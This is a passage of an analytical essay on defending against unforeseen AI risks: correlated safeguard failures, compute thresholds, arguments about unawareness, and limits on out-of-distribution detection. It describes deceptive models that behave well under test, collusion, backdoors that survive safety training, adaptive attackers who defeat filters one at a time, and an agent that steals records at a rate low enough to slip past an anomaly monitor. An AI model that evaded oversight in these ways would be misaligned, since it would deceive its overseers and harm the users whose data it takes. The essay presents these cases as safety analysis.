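With the shared cause, three safeguards provide almost all the benefit. The other seven reduce the risk only from 1.07 to 1.00 per cent. Together, the ten protect no better than one safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time. The company would reduce the risk far more by halving the probability of the shared cause than by adding an eleventh safeguard.

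The company could not discover any of this by testing the safeguards separately, because each would fail 10 per cent of the time in all three scenarios. It would have to test them together, and would need about 300 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the shared cause at least once. Those trials would help only if the shared cause could occur in them, so even thousands of them might reveal nothing about a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

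Dung and Mai then ask which conditions might defeat several existing methods of alignment at once. They consider seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with an AI that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
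- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then modifies them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but would not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and training then builds the combined skill into a stronger one.

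The table shows which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. "Cost" means that developers are unwilling or unable to adopt the technique, often because it makes their systems less capable. "Capability" means that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means that models learn early in training to pretend to have good values, and "collusion" means that AI systems conspire to defeat the technique. "Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many other areas, as researchers found in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code. "Evaluation" means that judging work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means that what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

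| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
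| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai's table differs from their text in the three cells with an asterisk. In the text, they count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, and describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and to collusion among AIs working on different parts of a task. The published version has the same discrepancies as the 2025 preprint. The text is probably the better guide on deception, because in their discussion they name debate and Scientist AI as the only exceptions. If the text is also right about collusion, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two.

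The methods that are easiest to add to current training also share the most failure modes. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have five of the seven in common, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, if the two are compatible. At least one of them should still work in six of the seven cases. But both depend on how models generalise from alignment training, and even one shared cause of failure limits how far combining them can reduce the risk.

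However, the table does not measure how often techniques fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still usually fail at different times. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and their list of failure modes incomplete. They also left out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions to a set of defences because these work so differently. The table is therefore better evidence about combining several training methods than about everything a company does for safety.

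The arithmetic also assumes that failures are accidental, but an intelligent adversary can create correlations between them. Suppose a company uses three filters, each of which lets through a random one in ten of an attacker's messages. If the filters are independent, he needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three. But if he can see which filter blocked him and change only the part of the message that triggered it, he can defeat them one at a time in about 30 attempts, 10 for each filter. He can then reuse the successful message, and all three filters will fail together every time.

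A deceptive model might similarly defeat training, evaluations and monitoring, all by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training together did not reliably remove the backdoor.

Defenders of defence in depth can accept all of this and still recommend it. Even with the shared cause, ten safeguards cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a large improvement though still far from one in ten billion. Developers can also look for safeguards that fail in different ways. Dung and Mai would often prioritise these over more reliable safeguards that overlap with existing defences. Suppose a company's present safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If it adds one that fails only 5 per cent of the time, but always when the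 present one has also failed, both will fail together 5 per cent of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20 per cent of the time, but independently, both will fail together 2 per cent of the time.

This is good advice, but it makes the measure less generic. To choose safeguards that fail in different circumstances, a company needs some idea of when each one fails, and it can only compare them on dangers that someone has described.

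### Legal thresholds for training compute

Some laws apply to an AI model only if training it used more than a certain amount of computing power ("compute"). Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to perform 10²⁶.

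The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as having "systemic risk" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The United States used 10²⁶ to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, which it withdrew in 2025. California also uses 10²⁶. Its heaviest duties fall on developers who have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

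These thresholds are precise. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and a regulator can check it against the company's records. The thresholds also aren't tied to any particular hazard, so they seem to show that a measure can be both generic and checkable. But they rest on the assumptions that danger grows with training compute and that a fixed number of operations corresponds to about the same level of danger from year to year.

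Good evidence links compute to capability. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for what a model can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that policymakers seemed to have converged on the 10²⁶ threshold "rather arbitrarily".

Critics gained a much stronger argument in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that the very largest Claude models may still have used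 more.

A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of the models that Anthropic, one of the leading companies, released in 2026. California's law could still cover Anthropic, because it applies to any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. But a competitor that had trained only models like the smaller Claudes would not count as a frontier developer, even if some of its models were among the most capable in the world.

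Kaplan's disclosure mainly undermines the assumption that a fixed amount of compute marks a fixed level of danger. It does little to refute the idea that more compute makes a model more capable, other things being equal, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The table shows how much they would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, according to several estimates of this progress.

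| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The sixfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The others appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which takes the lowest from earlier research on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The two highest are the ends of a range for models from 2023 to 2025 and include training after pretraining. Both are based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, so a typical developer would probably improve more slowly. Still, on Epoch's estimate, the compute needed to match today's 10²⁶ model would fall below even the European threshold within two years.

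To keep catching models of the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold about sixfold every year. But Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

David Sacks made a related complaint about a proposed American cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the cutoff could burden smaller developers and was about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's article, published days later, suggests that the gap is less than tenfold for most Claude models.

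Lawmakers therefore have to decide what a threshold is for. It should probably rise over time if they want to regulate the most capable models of the day, but it should fall if they want to regulate every model above some level of danger.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) offers the best defence, which is to treat the threshold as a first filter. Crossing it leads to further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, which helps to decide which safeguards are appropriate. Regulators should also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. A filter only has to pick out the models worth a closer look, so it doesn't have to measure danger accurately. European law already works somewhat like this, since a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing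 such a risk. The California Department of Technology has to consider each year whether the state law's definitions, set out on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, need updating.

This answers the complaint that compute is only a rough guide, but the filter's errors are not equally serious. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to run some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model below it may not be tested at all. Suppose the threshold misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and the evaluations catch 90 per cent of the rest, so that together they catch 72 per cent. However many evaluations the regulator adds, the total cannot exceed 80 per cent. When the threshold misses a dangerous model, every safeguard that depends on it fails too, which is a reason to set it low and accept some of the costs that worry Sacks.

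Compute is also a poor guide to some dangers even at a single moment. A small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen without being capable of much else. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That was a sensible fix, but it required naming a particular hazard. A limit on training also doesn't restrict how many copies of a model people run, so a network of agents like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe could consist entirely of models below the threshold.

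The same problem affects proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored computing clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Inspectors could monitor smaller clusters too, but there are many more of them and they are easier to hide.

Lawmakers could drop the threshold for some duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that California's experts recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. They also recommended giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers can write the shutdown power without specifying what might cause the emergency, whereas the cap targets one described danger.

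Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a measure closer to capability. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms can reduce loss without additional compute, so this kind of limit would account for some progress that a compute threshold misses.

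But Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing system would need to mitigate. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for these drawbacks by combining loss with other measurements.

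## Whether any strategy can be justified against dangers nobody has thought of

Critics of compute thresholds and layered defences look for a flawed assumption in each measure. Anthony DiGiovanni made an argument that would apply to every measure at once, in a 2025 series of essays for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them favour strategies they call robust, such as promoting peace and wisdom, following simple rules, or building up money and talent. DiGiovanni argues that nobody has shown these strategies to be robust to unawareness, that is, to possibilities that no one has considered.

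DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. To justify preferring action A to action B for the sake of everyone's welfare, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect this of either action, or to expect a tie.
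3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences, across the whole future, is that coarse.

It follows that concern for everyone's welfare gives no one a reason to prefer any action over another. In DiGiovanni's view, people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

### Expected value with unknown outcomes in it

The ordinary expected value of an action A is Σ p(w | A) · v(w), where the sum runs over every possible world w, p is its probability and v its value. Nobody can list these worlds. People have coarse descriptions such as "misaligned AI takes over", each covering futures of very different value, and a catch-all for everything else. The details can be filled in many ways, and the evidence does not single one out. DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single number with a set, which he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV):

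UEV(A) = { Eₚ[v | A] : p ∈ P }.

Here P contains every reasonable probability distribution, and each one gives its own expected value. A is better than B only if it does better under every distribution in P. If A does better under some distributions and B does better under others, the two are incomparable, which is different from a tie. An extra pound of pay would settle the choice between two exactly equally good jobs, but neither the pound nor a little extra evidence would settle it if the jobs were incomparable.

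DiGiovanni uses research on AI control as his worked example. He divides the future into four cases, according to whether rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else ends up in charge. The net effect of the research is the sum, across the four cases, of the change in each case's probability multiplied by that case's value.

| Assumption that changes | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Anything else | Net effect |
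|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent rule is worth 2.0 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent rule is worth 0.2 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| Research makes rogue AI less likely | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Research makes rogue AI more likely | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |

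He admits that the inputs are wild guesses, which is his point. Averaging the rows would not help, because the weights would be guesses too.

The result depends heavily on which distributions P contains. Someone who thinks it unreasonable to value benevolent human rule below rogue AI would remove the second row. In *AMA* (Tremlett, 2026), a public question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni said that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities. He includes all the candidates whenever choosing one seems arbitrary. His conclusion therefore depends on an informal judgement about what is arbitrary, and his opponents can reasonably judge differently.

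### Five defences of robust strategies

The simplest defence is that unknown effects cancel out. If nobody knows anything about a safeguard's undiscovered effects, they are as likely to be good as bad, so a developer can decide based on the effects she knows about. This reasoning is sometimes correct. Suppose an urn contains coins with every degree of bias, and each coin that favours heads is matched by one that favours tails equally. Anyone who draws a coin should give heads a probability of one half, and DiGiovanni agrees.

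He denies that the catch-all is like the urn, because discoveries change it. With an invented number, the steps are:

1. A developer assumes that the catch-all adds nothing, on balance, to the case for or against a safeguard.
2. Somebody discovers that the safeguard makes staff complacent, an effect she values at −3. Until then it was part of the catch-all.
3. If the catch-all's contents really did add up to zero, the rest must now add up to +3, so she should be more optimistic about what remains.
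4. But the discovery is also evidence that the safeguard has more bad effects of this sort, so she should be more pessimistic about what remains.
5. These adjustments would balance only by coincidence. Their sizes depend on how likely she was to notice this effect before others, which she has no good way to estimate.

A defender might say that zero was the right estimate before the discovery, because good and bad news were equally likely then. That may be true, but people have already discovered many side effects of safety measures, so nobody today is in that position. People can also suspect that the undiscovered effects are mostly good or mostly bad without being able to name one. For example, if most of the people studying a safeguard are paid to find its flaws, they have probably overlooked more benefits than flaws.

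Another defence is to treat the known considerations as a sample. A pollster who has interviewed a thousand voters can estimate what the rest think. Likewise, if most known considerations favour human oversight, most of the unknown ones probably do too, unless there is some reason to expect the opposite. DiGiovanni replies that the sample is far from random, because people notice the considerations that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that the founders of their field happened to raise. Not knowing which way such a sample is biased doesn't justify assuming that it is representative.

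For safety measures, at least, researchers could test how good the sample is by taking the safeguards people would have chosen based on an old list of failures and counting how many later failures those safeguards would have stopped. DiGiovanni proposes a similar test for forecasting. Researchers would compare methods across fields where important new considerations turn up at different rates, and see which methods still perform well as the rate increases.

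Defenders can also point to the past. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but would have done well to promote peace, reflection and good institutions. DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but considers it weak, because for two centuries the effects of peace depended mostly on human biology and human societies, and a future shaped by superintelligence might work very differently. The lesson also depends on the altruist's goal, since someone in 1800 who wanted above all to save souls might consider modern philosophy a disaster. The record is better evidence for people who share their predecessors' goal, such as keeping the population alive.

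A strategy that rests on "better-informed people make fewer mistakes" seems safer than one that requires a detailed forecast, because any step in an argument can fail and the simpler argument has fewer steps. DiGiovanni agrees that any one complicated effect is less likely than a simple one, but there may be a great many complicated effects. If a thousand effects each had a 1 per cent chance of happening, ten would happen on average. Together they could easily outweigh one simple effect of the same size unless they cancelled out, and he has already rejected the assumption that they would.

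The last defence is that our successors will know more and will have thought of more possibilities, so we should leave the problem to them, along with money, knowledge and influence, even though we can't predict how they will use these. This is close to the case for resilience and for buying time. DiGiovanni replies that these preparations also have side effects. Building a movement to make AI safe may draw attention to AI and speed it up. Helping the United States win a race to powerful AI may spread liberal values, but it may also make misaligned AI more likely. Even saving money could set an example that leads others to put off something urgent. He grants that such worries can look like nitpicking, and the worry about saving money does look like that. That worry matters only to someone who is counting every effect on the whole future and cannot say which effects are small.

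### How much of the argument reaches a ten-year goal

DiGiovanni does not think that unawareness undermines everyday decisions. On his account, people can trust their judgement when they understand well how their actions work and have a record of success in similar situations, as when treating a headache. He thinks nobody meets either condition when trying to improve the whole future. He also doubts that the arrival of superintelligence is familiar enough, even in the near term, for anyone to be sure that trying to prevent a catastrophe will do more good than harm.

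Suppose a government only wants to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people within the next ten years. It doesn't have to decide whether human rule would be better than AI rule in the distant future, so it can ignore the first two rows of the table. But the last two still matter, because research on AI control could make rogue AI more likely, for example by making companies complacent. So b, the share of unforeseen risk that a generic measure removes, could be negative in the earlier comparison of known and unforeseen risk.

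How likely that is depends on the measure. Engineers understand stop buttons and have long experience with them, so a company can be fairly confident that installing one will not cause a catastrophe. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore weak against stop buttons. Engineers have tested AI control only on systems much weaker than superintelligence. An international agreement to slow AI down would have no close precedent, and governments could respond to it in ways nobody expects, so the argument is stronger against such an agreement.

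One participant in *AMA* thought that the risk from wholly unforeseen events over the next 10 to 50 years might sometimes be small enough to ignore. Another disputed DiGiovanni's evidence that people often discover they have been doing harm, which includes the example of early campaigning about the dangers of AI that may have encouraged companies to build it. The participant replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 and that people were already making this criticism in 2015, so the campaigners had misjudged a risk they knew about. DiGiovanni answered that they knew of it only in outline and had not thought through how it would happen. If most surprises are like this, developers have a better chance than his argument suggests, because they can prepare for a danger they know in outline.

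### Replies from 2026

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published replies to DiGiovanni from an essay competition. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition attracted 76 entries and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is only modest evidence that his argument withstood the replies.

One essay on the judges' shortlist recommends ignoring unawareness for practical reasons. Suppose a box contains 100 balls, each red or blue, and the first 99 drawn are red. A person who began by treating every arrangement of colours as equally likely must still give the last ball a 50 per cent chance of being red, while a person who favoured simple patterns will be over 99 per cent sure that it is red. Logic does not require either starting point, but there is a practical reason to adopt the second, because only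 it lets people learn anything. The essay then recommends assuming at the start that the difference in value between two actions is usually small, about as large as the range of one person's welfare.

If the uncertainties follow bell curves, this assumption shrinks an estimate x with standard error τ to x · σ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ is the typical size of an effect. With σ = 1, a measured benefit of 1 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, while a speculative benefit of a million with an error of a million shrinks to about a millionth. The assumption would protect a charity that distributes malaria nets from far-fetched objections. But it would shrink the estimated benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe just as severely, unless the evidence for that benefit was very good, so it does little to justify generic AI safety measures.

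*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) considers policies that learn instead of single acts. dan.pandori discloses that Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and its code. The simulations include a choice between ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth nothing. An agent that acted only when a project was better under every distribution never acted in 300 runs, so it never learned. An agent that picked at random among the options it could not rule out gathered evidence and did as well as one with precise probabilities. But when there was a single choice and no feedback, a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

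In the essay's last model, an agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 a year or explore a new one. With probability p, the new field is worth 2 a year. Otherwise, exploring does damage c once and the agent goes back to the familiar field. Over T years, exploring is better when

p > (c + 1)/(T + c + 1).

With c = 50, p must exceed 0.34 for exploring to be justified if T is 100, but only 0.09 if T is 500. An agent who can say only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if she has 500 years, even under DiGiovanni's strict rule. DiGiovanni replied that exploring reveals some considerations but perhaps not all the ones that matter, and that nobody knows T. He also denied having said that people should do nothing when their options are incomparable.

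A more serious limitation for AI safety is that the model assumes the agent survives her mistakes. If a bad first contact destroyed everything for the remaining years, exploring would be worth at most 2pT, compared with T for staying put, so exploring would be better only if p exceeded one half, however long the horizon. The essay's argument therefore supports trying things whose failures are survivable and taking measures that keep failures survivable, but it doesn't support building a system that could kill everyone in order to learn what it does.

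The winning entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), uses DiGiovanni's own rule against his conclusion. Suppose nobody can say how probable some claim is. One bet pays 100 if the claim is true, another pays 100 if it is false, and a third option pays 40 for certain. Neither bet is better than the 40 under every probability. But tossing a coin to choose between the bets is, because its expected payoff is always 50. So some options can in principle be ruled out even under severe uncertainty, though finding them in practice is harder. Thornley proposed a test that compares an action with slight variations on it, such as donating a cent more or a cent less, but a reader found a flaw and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work.

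*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) objects that a single probability distribution can make two actions incomparable, however many others rank the actions the opposite way. It proposes measuring how strongly the whole set of distributions favours one action. One suggested index is the distance between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of expected value, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If A's expected value ranges from −10 to 30 and B's from −12 to 8, the index is 12/30, or 0.4 in favour of A. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the idea novel but thought the ends of such ranges are too vague for the index to guide many real choices.

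Afonso (2026), in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, argues against using sets of distributions at all. He assumes that a person's choice depends only on how likely each action makes each outcome under each distribution, not on how the actions are labelled. He also assumes reflective stability, meaning that a rational person would choose to keep her decision rather than hand it to someone who would act differently.

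Suppose an agent has two buttons and two models of what they do. Under model 1, A causes some event and B prevents it. Under model 2, B causes it and A prevents it. Swapping the buttons leaves the situation unchanged, so she must press each with probability one half. If she can instead hand the decision to a stand-in who presses A 75 per cent of the time, reflective stability requires her to keep it. In a variant, a coin toss comes first. After heads she faces the same buttons, but after tails the event is certain under model 1 and impossible under model 2. The stand-in now always presses B, and again she must keep the decision.

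| Who decides | Chance of the event, model 1 | Chance of the event, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She does, no coin | 50% | 50% |
| Stand-in, no coin | 75% | 25% |
| She does, with the coin | 75% | 25% |
| Stand-in, with the coin | 50% | 50% |

She chooses 50/50 over 75/25 without the coin, but reverses that choice with it. The options are the same in both cases, so her choices contradict each other, and no decision rule can satisfy all the assumptions.

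Reflective stability looks like the condition to give up. Before the toss, always pressing B makes sense because it offsets what would happen after tails, but that reason is gone once the coin has landed heads. A person might sensibly want to bind herself in advance, which reflective stability forbids. Afonso also considers weakening that condition, and allows that there may be no right way to behave in such a state. The result is a problem for anyone who wants a tidy theory of choice under unawareness, but it does not show that any particular safeguard is worth having.

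### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a specific way for a safeguard to backfire. A rock climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so it is kinder to refuse. They apply this reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
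2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and his co-authors present as a puzzle the argument that people should not provide AI safety measures, and they invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make them more dangerous over time.

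The first premise matters most. Suppose the dangerous period lasts ten years, a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the potential damage grows by 50% each year. The table includes only the first failure.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of ten years without failure | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.89 |
| 10% | 35% | 5.46 |
| 1% | 90% | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.11 |

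Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent nearly triples the expected damage, because failures come later and do more harm. Cutting it to 1 per cent brings the expected damage below its level at 50 per cent. A mediocre safeguard can therefore be worse than a poor one, but a very good safeguard is better than either if the danger eventually ends. If the danger never ends and the chance of failure never falls to zero, the safeguard will eventually fail.

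Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become good enough, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires precision, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are serious reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that failure is certain.

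A larger first failure also doesn't always mean more harm in total. Cappelen and his co-authors give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but it is clearly right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure what will happen anyway, and that safety may attract investment and bring the final disaster forward. They admit that such cases are complicated. DiGiovanni's argument is a problem for this reply, because anyone who cannot compare the long-run effects of safeguards cannot conclude that safeguards make things worse.

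The third premise fits some measures much better than others. Training that makes a model reliable enough to sell also helps its developer afford a more powerful one, much as chalk helps the climber. But in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, a reader objects that safety advocates mainly call for pausing or halting development, which would keep the climber where she is. The second premise fails for measures that limit the damage. Cappelen and his co-authors concede that handles fixed to the mountain could be a great idea because the climber can grab them as she falls, even though they also help her climb higher.

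## Experiments on defences facing failures they were not built for

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say how a strategy will fare against possibilities nobody has considered. Machine-learning researchers can test this on a small scale for individual defences. They build a defence with some failures in mind, keep others out of its training, and count how many of the withheld failures it stops. This is an attempt to estimate the share of unforeseen risk that a measure removes, called b in the earlier comparison.

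### The limit on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the most direct attempt to defend against surprises. It flags inputs that differ from the data a system learned from. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays should decline to diagnose a picture of a knee. An AI company might similarly want a monitor that learns what its agents normally do and raises an alarm at anything unusual.

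Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector can guarantee better results than chance unless its designers assume something about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Suppose a monitor has learned to treat 10 to 50 database queries an hour as normal for an agent. An agent that steals customer records at 200 queries an hour will set off the alarm, but one that steals a single record with each of 30 ordinary queries an hour will not. The company can make the monitor also check the size of each query or the time of day, but every version will treat some range of behaviour as normal, and a new danger may fall entirely within it.

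The proof works because a detector reduces each input to a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Very different inputs can have the same score. In Zhang and her co-authors' example, normal inputs are points scattered around a centre in two dimensions, following a bell curve in each direction. The score is how probable a point is, which depends only on its distance from the centre. A detector that flags every point more than 2.45 units away raises false alarms on 5 per cent of normal points.

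If every point moves onto a single diagonal line and keeps its distance from the centre, the new pattern looks nothing like the old one, but 5 per cent of its points still lie more than 2.45 units from the centre. The detector flags 5 per cent of both the strange points and the normal ones, so it does no better than picking points at random. Designers could add a rule that flags points too close to the diagonal, but some other pattern would get past that rule. More data would not help, because this detector already uses the exact distribution of normal points.

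Real detectors also fail because of errors in their models. Image models trained on animals and vehicles have rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the pictures they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to model error, and show how small such errors can be. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 foreign ones that should never occur. If a model wrongly gives the foreign images 1 per cent of the total probability, spread evenly, each gets 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each normal image gets slightly less. The model gives normal images 99 per cent of the probability and still ranks every foreign image above every normal one. Better models could fix this kind of failure, but not the kind in the proof.

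Later theorists asked which assumptions are enough for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if a detector's error approaches the lowest possible level as its training data grows. They proved that it is not learnable if designers allow for every possible combination of normal and unfamiliar inputs, and in some cases not even when the two never overlap. But it is learnable in several practical cases, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They advise designers to use different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. An extension of this work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers a second common measure of performance and also concludes that a universal algorithm might not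 exist.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. If every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every normal one, a detector can accept anything closer than that to a training example and flag everything else. It will never miss an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as it sees more normal examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have properties like this one.

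Critics of generic measures are right that the detector relies on an assumption about the danger, namely the known distance. But this assumption is much weaker than a threat model, because it does not specify a cause, a path or a harm. It is also more plausible for some dangers than for others. A broken sensor may well produce readings far outside the normal range, whereas a model that schemes against its developers would have a reason to keep its behaviour within that range.

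The impossibility proofs concern the worst case, and real dangers may be easier to detect. Experiments are needed to find out how often a defence works on failures its designers did not prepare for.

### Attacks withheld from training

Adversarial training is a standard defence for image classifiers. Researchers alter pictures to fool the classifier, then train it to label the altered pictures correctly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), researchers trained classifiers against familiar attacks and tested them on six others. One limited the sum of all the changes to a picture. The others warped the picture, altered its compressed form, or covered it with artificial fog, snow or patterned noise.

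Each classifier's score was its accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that same attack could achieve. An undefended classifier averaged 14.0 on the six withheld attacks. Training against a familiar attack that limits the overall size of the change, measured as a straight-line distance, raised the average to 50.7. Classifiers trained against the attack they faced mostly scored between 80 and 100, so training against a different attack gave roughly half the benefit of training against the attack actually used. The classifier trained on the familiar attack improved substantially on every withheld attack except fog, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 86.7 to 76.8 per cent.

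The most popular form of adversarial training at the time limited how much each pixel could change. The table shows the results as the researchers trained classifiers against larger changes of this kind.

| Largest change to a pixel in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score on the familiar attack | Average score on the withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
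| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped against both the familiar attack and the withheld ones. Beyond a limit of about 8, more training made the classifier resist the familiar attack better and the others worse. A developer who tested only against the familiar attack would have chosen the classifier trained at 16, although the one trained at 4 resisted the withheld attacks better. Training against both familiar attacks at once took twice the computing power and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

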